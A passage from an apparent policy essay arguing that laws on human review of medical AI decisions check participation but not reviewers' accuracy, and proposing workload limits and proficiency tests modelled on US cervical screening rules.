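The privacy laws come closest to requiring a real review, but their test is whether a person took a genuine part in the decision, so a careful doctor who misses most of the AI's errors would pass. None of the laws in the table requires a hospital to measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch or how often they wrongly override it. An inspector can also check a doctor's signature much more easily than the quality of the doctor's attention.

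Lawmakers have regulated the quality of human review before. US rules for cervical screening allow one person to examine no more than 100 slides by microscope in 24 hours. These reviewers must also take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses, and those who fail repeatedly need retraining. Regulators could set similar limits and tests for people who review AI decisions. Tests would be easiest to write for scans, where a biopsy or later follow-up can establish the right answer. A test for prescription renewals would need cases with missing or conflicting records, because a reviewer who only practised on complete ones might never learn to notice a missing potassium result.
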